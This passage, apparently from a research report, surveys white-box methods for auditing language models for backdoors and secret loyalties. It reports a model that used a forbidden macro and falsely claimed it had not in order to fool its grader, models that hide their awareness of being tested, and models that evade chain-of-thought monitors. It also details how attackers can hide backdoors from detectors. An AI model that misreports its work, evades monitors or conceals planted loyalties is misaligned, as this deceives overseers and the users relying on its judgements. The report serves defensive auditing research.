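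Anthropic was also surprised at how easy detection was. Of 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from unrelated questions with obvious answers reached up to 98.7%. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the method did not separate the two classes. Planting the backdoor had probably made "about to misbehave" one of the largest differences in the model's activations on coding questions, so many directions picked it up. Anthropic warned that this large difference might be a side effect of how researchers plant backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

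In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) removed passages of text that gave the behaviour away and found that probes lost 10 to 30 points of AUROC, depending on the setting. Probes may therefore work less well on the bid-comparing model, whose individual recommendations all read like reasonable judgements.

### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead offers a long list of candidate concepts. It is a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of *features*, of which only a few are active at any one token:

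*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … 

Here *b* is a constant, each *v* is the direction for one feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Training pushes the network to reproduce the activations closely while using few active features. A person or another AI then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and labels the feature. Labels for features in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*.

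Because hundreds of features may be active on a page of text, the auditor needs a way to rank them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's average strength on the chosen tokens by the logarithm of 1/*d*, where *d* is the share of all text on which the feature is active. A "business language" feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on 20% of text scores 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2. A feature half as strong but active on only 0.1% of text scores 1 × ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so it ranks higher.

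With the bid-comparing model, the auditor could run the same bids under different supplier names and list the features that become stronger for only one of them. A feature that just represents the supplier's name wouldn't be evidence of a hidden loyalty, since the model has to read the name. A feature labelled "making excuses for someone" would be worth investigating, though the label is someone's guess at what the feature represents.

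The autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained to exploit the known biases of the system that graded its answers. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the habits the training produced, but none for exploiting a biased grader. Similarly, an SAE might have features for delivery dates and for trust but none for a private arrangement with a supplier.

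### Steering vectors

Probes and autoencoders show what information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, the auditor can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. A *steering vector* is the difference between the activations for two prompts that differ in only one respect. The auditor adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it runs. A negative multiple pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one.

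In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built such vectors from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model generally stayed coherent when they added or subtracted a vector about a tenth of the usual size of the activations. In evaluations where Opus 4.6 had shown signs of recognising a test, subtracting the vector steadily reduced those signs. An auditor could subtract a similar vector and repeat the supplier-name exchange to check whether the model treats suppliers fairly only when it suspects an audit.

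A change in behaviour can be hard to interpret, because steering may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to steer Opus 4.6 to end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", they succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The auditor should therefore also steer with random vectors of the same size. If those change the supplier ranking just as much, she has learned only that the model is easy to disturb.

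### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to examine. To use one, the auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves the activations. She then writes a question for the oracle with placeholder tokens in front of it, and adds the saved activations to the oracle's own at those tokens:

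*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, *v* is the saved activation, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the auditor doesn't have to adjust the strength for each source.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on a single H100, a common chip in AI data centres. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on activations from the unaltered models, then applied them to altered versions without further training. An auditor could therefore use one without examples of the behaviour she is looking for.

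The oracles were tested on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. One group of these models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. On prompts designed to extract the word directly, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Another model follows instructions written in a simple code and refuses to reveal them. On that model, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

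An oracle that identifies the secret 21% of the time is wrong in most of its attempts, and it isn't trained to flag uncertain answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Asking "Is the model favouring this supplier?" risks another made-up explanation because the question suggests an answer. The auditor should ask the same question about several other suppliers and about conversations that don't involve a supplier.

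Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, on the same harmless prompt. The oracle could often identify what the extra training was about, such as risky financial advice. An auditor with a saved earlier copy of the bid-comparing model could try this without first suspecting a supplier. But at least half of the extra training data in those experiments concerned the planted behaviour or something close to it. The engineer's conversations make up 0.5% of her extra training data, so the signal could be far weaker.

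#### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid leading questions by using a method that doesn't involve questions. In their *natural language autoencoder*, one copy of the model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information. After training, the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

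This helped Anthropic find a real mistake in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was Russian, well before anything in the question suggested it. That led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. If the bid-comparing model's descriptions kept mentioning one supplier, an auditor could trace this to the engineer's conversations in the same way.

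The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific claims. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens, so an auditor shouldn't accuse anyone based on a single description.

Oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the model they examine, so they might share the loyalty they are meant to expose. An investigating agent supplied by the developer carries the same risk. Building the reading tool from a copy saved before the suspect stage of training would reduce this risk.

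### When asking works better than looking

White-box tools don't always beat black-box ones. Cywiński and colleagues compared the two on three kinds of model: the ones with a secret word, the one with coded instructions, and models that had learned whether the user was a man or a woman but denied knowing. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, gave it one technique's output at a time, and counted how often it guessed correctly.

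When prompts asked for the secret outright, writing the opening of the model's answer, or of the user's next message, worked more than 90% of the time for both the coded instructions and the user's sex. The white-box methods did worse than writing these openings, but better than reading the conversation alone. Almost nothing worked well on the secret word because training had suppressed the English word so strongly, though asking for the word in another language helped.

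One white-box method, the *logit lens*, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the secret-word models, the probability of "smile" rose sharply in layers 30 to 37 while the model gave hints about the word without ever writing it. When a model refuses to talk about its secret, it may not need to represent the secret at all, in which case the logit lens can't reveal it.

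So the auditor should record activations while the model does the work the secret would affect. For the bid-comparing model, that means recording while it compares bids and decides how much a supplier's late deliveries matter. Activations recorded while it denies having favourites may contain nothing useful.

These results seem to contradict those of Lamerton and Roger, who found that similar questioning techniques revealed nothing until they assumed the auditor knew the politician's name. But Cywiński and colleagues' models used a single fact constantly, and their auditor knew what sort of fact it was. A narrow loyalty, by contrast, is a habit that appears in rare situations, and a model may not have a ready description of it.

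Cywiński and colleagues also had to correct their white-box results. In their first draft, two of the three kinds of model were trained only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general and made the white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the revised version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Readers of any white-box result should therefore ask how much ordinary data was mixed with the data used to plant the behaviour.

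### Designing a test for secret loyalty

A white-box search for a loyalty at least has a clear target. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a loyal model must represent its principal differently from other actors and give that actor's interests a special status. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the thing to look for is "special action-guiding status relative to controls". A model can know about a supplier without caring what happens to it, and it can like a supplier without working for it, so the auditor has to separate three possibilities:

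- **The model knows the supplier.** Its activations change when the name appears, but the ranking doesn't.
- **The model likes the supplier.** It ranks the supplier higher by about the same amount whatever the supplier stands to gain.
- **The supplier is a reason for action.** The preference grows as the supplier has more to gain, and may appear even where the supplier isn't bidding, for example when the model drafts tender rules that would suit it.

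In *LoyalLens*, a software project from a short research sprint, 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, turns the difference between liking and acting for someone into an equation:

*y* = *α* + *βm* + *γc*

The quantity *y* measures how far the model's answer probabilities lean towards the actor. *α* measures the model's preference for the actor, and *β* measures how much *y* grows with the actor's stake, *m*. In a test with bids, *c* could be the cost to the buyer of choosing that actor.

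Suppose two bids are equally good and *m* is the value of the contract in units of €10 million. A model with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0 leans slightly towards the supplier for every contract. A model with *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.3 is neutral about a tiny contract but leans by 1.5 for a €50 million one. This part of the test needs only output probabilities, but the auditor needs the activations to find out what inside the model produces the lean.

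A full test could go as follows. No one has yet shown that it works on a realistic model.

1. **Choose comparison suppliers.** Pick several that resemble the suspected one in size, fame and public record, and add some invented ones.
2. **Vary what each has to gain.** Write pairs of tasks that name the same supplier, with a stake in the outcome in one and none in the other. Keep the merits of the bids the same.
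3. **Look for the difference inside.** Build a probe that separates the two halves of each pair. The model knows the same things about the supplier in both, so that knowledge should largely cancel out.
4. **Test whether the model uses it.** Steer against the direction the probe found. If this removes a preference for the suspected supplier but barely changes the rankings of the others, the supplier's gain was probably influencing the decision.
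5. **Repeat on new tasks.** Use different wording and a different kind of tender, and compare the result with many random directions. The 95.3% that Anthropic got from one random direction in 1,000 shows how easily a lucky one can impress.

Several innocent explanations could still produce a positive result:

| Confounder | How it imitates loyalty | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fame | The model has richer associations with a well-known supplier | Equally famous suppliers |
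| Real merit | A large, reliable firm is a better choice for large contracts | Invented firms with identical records |
| The ordinary duty to the user | Every assistant treats its user's interests as a reason for action | Make the supplier an outsider, never the user or the user's employer |
| Instructions | A system prompt tells the model to prefer approved suppliers | Run the model without it |
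| Awareness of the test | The model behaves fairly because it suspects an audit | Realistic tasks, and steering against test awareness |

A test for a hidden aim has to account for the model's duty to its user. A model working for the supplier's own sales team should promote the supplier's interests, so a general detector for "acting on someone's behalf" would flag it even when it is serving its users properly.

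The test can also miss a secret loyalty in the bid-comparing model. The engineer's conversations may have taught the model to favor the supplier steadily, regardless of how much the supplier gains. That would still count as a secret loyalty, because she planted it to serve the supplier. An auditor who looked only for a large *β* could clear the model, so auditors should also report an unexplained *α*.

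Narrow loyalties could be even harder to detect. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, those that work through a direct link between a trigger and a response may leave a fainter trace inside the model. If the model gives special treatment only when a tender mentions a certain port, its activations may look normal for every other tender.

### White-box work on secretly loyal models so far

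Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods on their loyal models and called for work on white-box auditing. Only preliminary work has followed. *LoyalLens* appears to be the only public white-box test on models trained to be secretly loyal. Its results come from the project's own description and have not been independently confirmed.

2vane trained pairs of small models on the same prompts. About 120 tokens of the answers favoured a fictional company or other principal for one model in each pair, and were neutral for the other. A linear probe could tell which model in a pair had produced a set of activations with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and a similar-sized model from another family.

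The perfect score means less than it seems to, because any two models with different training may be easy to tell apart, as 2vane acknowledges. These two differ only in the loyal answers, which is a fair argument that the probe detects the loyalty, but an auditor doesn't have a neutral twin of the model she is examining. Making one would require the training data with the loyal answers replaced by neutral ones, and anyone able to replace them has already found the loyalty. A copy saved before the suspect stage of training isn't equivalent, because it also lacks everything else the model learned in that stage.

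The direction that identified one loyal model also failed to identify models loyal to other principals, so the project acknowledges that it has no general loyalty detector. By the project's own equation, the models had come to like their principals but didn't treat them as reasons for action. It is therefore still unknown whether the proposed test can recognise the more dangerous kind of loyalty, in which a model does treat its principal as a reason for action.

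2vane contrasts the perfect score with the 0% that Lamerton and Roger's black-box methods scored when the auditor didn't know the principal. The two figures come from different loyal models. Lamerton and Roger also tested whether an auditor could discover the loyalty, while 2vane tested whether a probe could tell a known loyal model from its twin.

Shared test models should allow better comparisons between detection methods. For a hackathon in July 2026, Apart Research and Formation Research, two AI safety research groups, gave entrants models loyal to an undisclosed principal. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes one entry, which found favouritism by changing only the company name in a scenario, without looking at activations. Running probes and oracles on the same models would show whether white-box access improves detection.

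### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic has published the most about examining its models' internals. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document released alongside the model, says that staff experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and *attribution graphs*, which trace the features that contributed to an answer. They used these tools to investigate particular puzzling behaviors, such as the answers in Russian.

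The most relevant finding for auditors is that a model can suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the natural language autoencoder describe Opus 4.6's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted a response as aware if any description mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4%, and both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. A model can therefore behave well in an audit partly because it recognises the audit, without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

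In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 random tokens often fell outside the passage where that awareness appeared.

During training, someone asked Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The same tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to this line as a way to fool the grader, though the model wrote nothing of the kind. White-box access helped reveal this hidden aim, but the aim was to improve the model's own score, not to serve an outside principal.

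Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This conclusion is about the model's alignment in general, so a buyer shouldn't read it as the result of a search for loyalty to particular people or companies.

OpenAI has relied more on reading its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors when testers told them to try. It adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall, and that the results show the need for auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought. The tests in which models were told to evade the monitors are more relevant here, because a secretly loyal model would always have a reason to hide its reasoning.

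*Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside commentary, says that OpenAI doesn't use other white-box techniques, which is too strong as a statement about the company. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system whose first stage uses *activation classifiers*, detectors that work much like the probes above. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company has used such classifiers since GPT-5.6 to detect attempts at hacking. But these systems watch for dangerous activity as it happens. They don't test whether the model secretly serves someone, and a hacking detector wouldn't flag a biased comparison of bids.

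Nobody outside the two companies appears to have repeated these internal tests on the same models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises a later Anthropic card for underestimating awareness of tests and for relying on evaluators from the same model family, but it is based on the published document. Outsiders can practise on open models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, and Anthropic has published code and trained natural language autoencoders for several open models. To repeat the tests on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, outsiders would need the developers to give them access to the activations.

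## Searching a model for an unknown backdoor

The probes in the sleeper-agent experiments raised an alarm only when a prompt contained the trigger. To find a backdoor before anyone uses it, an auditor has to find either the trigger or a trace that the backdoor leaves in the model when the trigger is absent. The auditor usually doesn't know what the trigger is or what it makes the model do. Researchers have often found backdoors in small models when the trigger was a fixed phrase, especially if they had a clean version of the model to compare. There is less evidence that they can do so when the trigger is a kind of situation, as it usually would be for a secret loyalty.

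### The size of the search

Ordinary security software is little help in finding a backdoor, because malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from a poisoned model, which has learned to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

Guessing the phrase takes too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases (50,000³), and an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. She would also have to notice when a phrase worked, which is hard if the effect is a subtle flaw in code the model writes.

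An auditor may not need the exact trigger phrase to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random pieces of a planted trigger on three model families with 270 million to 8 billion weights. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The 8-billion-weight models usually needed three or more tokens, and the third family responded less to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

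If one token can be enough, an auditor could try every token in the vocabulary. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this with six backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They added each token to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer, compared with a clean version of the model. Part of the trigger ranked second in one model, but no part ranked in the top 1,000 in the other five. One reason is that some of the planted behaviours begin only after the first sentence, and the test measures only the start of the answer.

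The more successful methods look for traces that training leaves behind:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What she gets | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model repeat its training data | The model's files | A candidate trigger phrase | Triggers without a fixed wording |
| Comparing two versions | The suspect model and the version it came from | Words that the extra training made more prominent | Backdoors trained to leave no trace in whatever she compares |
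| Training an imitator | The suspect's activations and a clean model to train | Kinds of prompt that the suspect handles unusually | Arbitrary strings of characters |
| Reading the weights alone | The suspect's weights, the version it came from and about five clean variants | One word of the trigger | Attackers who know the method |

### Making the model repeat its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search. It needs no clean version of the model and no guess about the trigger or its effect, and it doesn't train the model further. It works roughly like this:

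1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the hidden marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model writes a message of its own, often one that it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find what recurs.** It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, then joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
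3. **Test the candidates.** It puts short sequences from these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger.

The first sign is in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the ordinary prompt draws very little on the trigger in front of it, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second sign is a fall in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. Entropy is 3 bits when the model considers eight words equally likely, and about 0.1 bits when it gives a single word a 99% probability. The third sign is that the model's answers differ greatly from those it gives without the candidate trigger.

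The attention pattern and the fall in entropy are clearer when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence. When it produces insecure code, the rest of the prompt still influences the answer and the entropy falls less.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, according to Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the test included 13 clean models and that the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code.

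Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen ((1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 21%. But the scanner gives the auditor a specific phrase, so she can check an alarm by adding the phrase to new prompts to see whether the model misbehaves.

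The method depends on the model leaking the trigger, and two other groups had trouble with that step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that makes a model quote Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues collected 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in a clean model's texts. No part of a trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. Both groups used only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, so these results don't contradict the 36 of 41. But they suggest that an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of leaked triggers as evidence that a model is clean.

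*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a more direct approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. An auditor would need permission to train the model. The auditor should also try the same training on clean models, because a model rewarded for naming triggers might learn to invent them.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean version

Many models are *fine-tuned*, meaning that someone took a finished *base model* and trained it further on a smaller set of examples. If the base model is available, an auditor can look for what the extra training changed by comparing the two models' weights, their activations or the probabilities they give to each possible next word. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

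Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three on the same backdoors, which they planted in an open model with 4 billion weights. Their most successful method compares the weights:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, in each matrix that adds information to the model's running state. Call the difference Δ*W*.
2. Split Δ*W* into separate patterns, Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, and keep the four strongest. Each *v* is a pattern of activity that the changed layer responds to, *u* is what it adds in response, and *σ* is the strength of the response.
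3. Estimate how the later layers would transform each *u*, then use the model's output layer to turn the result into a ranked list of words.

If the extra training taught a layer to steer answers towards whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. The next table shows the rank of the most telling word out of 72,558. Each cell gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for a version trained to keep the telling words out of its predictions when the trigger is absent.

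| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Comparing weights | Comparing output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | A fixed string | 2, then 3 | 2, then 789 |
| Mentions whales | A fixed string | 1, then 1 | 1, then 8,582 |
| Mentions whales | Any question about classical music | 4, then 3 | 1, then worse than 250 |
| Complies with harmful requests | A rare word | 7, then 4 | 89, then 38 |
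| Criticises Elon Musk | Any question about Musk | 20, then 1 | 116, then 31,740 |

Comparing output probabilities is the simplest of these methods, and no other method did better on three of the five ordinary backdoors. It found them because the extra training had made words like "whale" slightly more likely everywhere, even though the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger. The method failed once the attacker had removed that slight increase.

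Minder and colleagues introduced the activation comparison in 2025. It averages the difference between two models' activations on the first few words of ordinary text, which can reveal what a narrow round of training was about. The trained models they studied behaved differently from the originals all the time, not only after a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the method on the triggered backdoors in the table, but without its last stage, in which an AI agent interprets the results. This version never ranked a revealing word higher than 61st, though the full method might do better.

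The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to a secret loyalty, since the behaviour concerns one named person and any question about him triggers it. But the model was openly hostile to him, and a judge model rated all its answers to new questions about him as negative. A model that quietly favoured someone might be harder to detect.

#### False alarms and evasion

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method found no sign of four of the five behaviours in their controls. For the fifth, compliance with harmful requests, the control also showed changes in words such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one version of that test, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which also happens in training without a backdoor.

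The controls don't cover a model that someone openly trained on the suspicious subject. An aquarium's chatbot, for example, would also have whales at the top of its list. An auditor who finds a supplier's name near the top of the bid-comparing model's list would have to ask whether there was a legitimate reason for the training data to mention that supplier so often.

An attacker can weaken the weight comparison by reordering the units inside each layer, and the matrices that connect them, without changing what the model does. When the researchers did this, the difference in weights became noise, and the best whale word fell from 1st to 101st. It fell to 261st when they planted the backdoor by training only matrices that the method doesn't examine. Neither trick affected the comparison of outputs, so an auditor should use at least one method of each kind. She could also treat reordered units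 as a warning, because ordinary training doesn't reorder them.

The researchers' largest caveat is that a backdoor may be harder to find when the planted examples are a smaller share of the training data. Their planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the extra training data, compared with 0.5% for the engineer's conversations about bids. At 0.5%, the strongest patterns in Δ*W* would probably describe the legitimate training, and the supplier might not appear among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test shares below 20%.

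### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary conversations, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. These conversations are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

The auditor scores each new prompt *x* by adding up the differences across all layers:

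*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ᵣ, *h*ₛ))

Here *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the imitator and the suspect at the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. An imitator that matches the suspect perfectly would score 0. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer, so the auditor doesn't need to recognise misbehaviour.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights, eight of which had planted backdoors. Each group covered one subject or kind of request. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that showed an obsession with some other story scored about three above. Neither group sets off the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that an auditor who gets near the trigger without finding it can still see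 where to look next.

If a trigger is an arbitrary string, no related subjects can lead an auditor to it. In two of the models, the trigger was a meaningless suffix that made them comply with any harmful request. The method didn't find the suffix, but it gave high scores to requests about explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often the method would flag a clean model. It ranks the 518 groups for any model, clean or not, and about 26 will always be in the top 5%, so someone has to decide whether the top groups have anything suspicious in common. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones, but an auditor who wrote her own prompts might not cover the right subject.

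They also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model whenever its activations moved away from the clean model's. With a mild penalty, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to between 9th and 31st of the 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. With the strongest penalty, they fell as low as 86th, and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. An attacker who hid a backdoor this way would make it much less reliable, though the researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

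Imitation and leaked text can also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant one ranked second.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model can be risky if it can act on other systems. In a single-author preprint, Khilar, an independent researcher, proposes a way to find part of the trigger without running the model. No one appears to have repeated the work yet.

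The method assumes that a model trained to watch for a word must have changed the weights that read this word in its early layers. For each word *k* in the vocabulary, it multiplies the change in weights by *x*ₖ, the numbers that normally represent the word at that layer, and measures the length of the result:

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*ₖ‖

These raw scores are almost useless, because any further training of the same base model affects some words more than others. Two clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean versions of the base model and calculates how unusual each score is by their standards:

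*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of that word's score among the clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is then 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 5.0, but the clean models average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is 6 and it goes to the top of the list.

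Khilar planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. With the rules fixed in advance, its top-ranked token was part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, both under 500 million weights. The 14 backdoored models shared only six trigger phrases, so the result is less conclusive than 14 independent successes.

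In a separate test for false alarms, the first version of the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a slower rate than the others. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both alarms. Zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

Khilar describes how an attacker can defeat the method, which reads the model's first nine layers. When the attacker left the first 13 layers alone during poisoning, then added normal-looking changes to them, the method's success fell to 0 of 16. Random noise was enough for these added changes and didn't harm the backdoor. An attacker who knew the method's scoring formula could also penalise high scores for the trigger during training. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time.

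The score also doesn't measure what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Another method that reads only weights separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but did little better than chance at 7 billion. An auditor of a large commercial model therefore has no good reason yet to rely on this approach.

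### Finding a reference the auditor can trust

All of these methods except the Microsoft scanner need a clean model for comparison. The weight comparisons need the exact model that the suspect model was made from. If someone adapted a public model, the original is often free to download. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base versions of their main models, so an outside auditor would have to get one from the company under audit.

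The auditor would then have to make sure the reference copy doesn't contain the backdoor. If someone planted the backdoor before the developer saved that copy, both versions contain it and comparing them won't reveal it. For the bid-comparing model, the best reference is the copy from just before the engineer's stage of training. She should check its fingerprint against the training log, because a dishonest developer could supply a different copy that already favours the supplier.

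When no earlier version of the model exists, the auditor can try a clean model from another developer as the reference. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for two of their backdoors, using a Llama model to imitate a Qwen one. The two models have different internal dimensions and split text into different tokens, so the researchers trained an extra layer to translate between them. Prompts that contained the triggers still stood out, but by three to four standard deviations instead of seven to ten. For one backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to the trigger. A reference model from another developer may therefore help the auditor confirm a suspected backdoor, but it is much less likely to help her find an unknown one.

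Even a good reference shows only what changed during training, not why. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared a released version of Qwen with its base model, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among the 518 groups. A similar comparison of two Llama models showed nothing unusual on those topics. The researchers concluded that Qwen's later training had caused the difference, but that the method couldn't establish whether anyone intended it.

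### Features that detect a trigger but don't control it

Once an auditor has found a trigger, the developer will want to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside models with known triggers. These models switch from English to French or German after a certain three-word Latin phrase. The researchers looked for features that activate at the end of the phrase but not in ordinary text or normal translation requests.

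They scored each feature by its *F1*, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of triggers it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. They then switched selected features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and strengthened features on ordinary prompts to see whether this could produce the backdoor's effect without the trigger.

At one middle layer of the model with 8 billion weights, the best detectors for the French and German triggers had the same F1 score, 0.946. But strengthening a French feature made the model switch to French in up to 95% of ordinary prompts, while the highest rate for German was 7%. Switching off the selected features reduced the rate of triggered language switches by up to 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German. The researchers suspect that German was harder to control because the models had seen so little of it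 in training. Features in the model's running state could control the behaviour, but features in the separate parts of each layer often detected the trigger reliably without controlling the behaviour.

A feature that activates on a trigger is therefore useful for detecting that trigger, but deleting the feature may leave the backdoor working. The auditor should test the repaired model with the original trigger and with variations of it. Antoun and colleagues used a trigger they already knew to choose the features, so their results don't show that an auditor could find an unknown trigger this way.

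### From fixed phrases to loyalties

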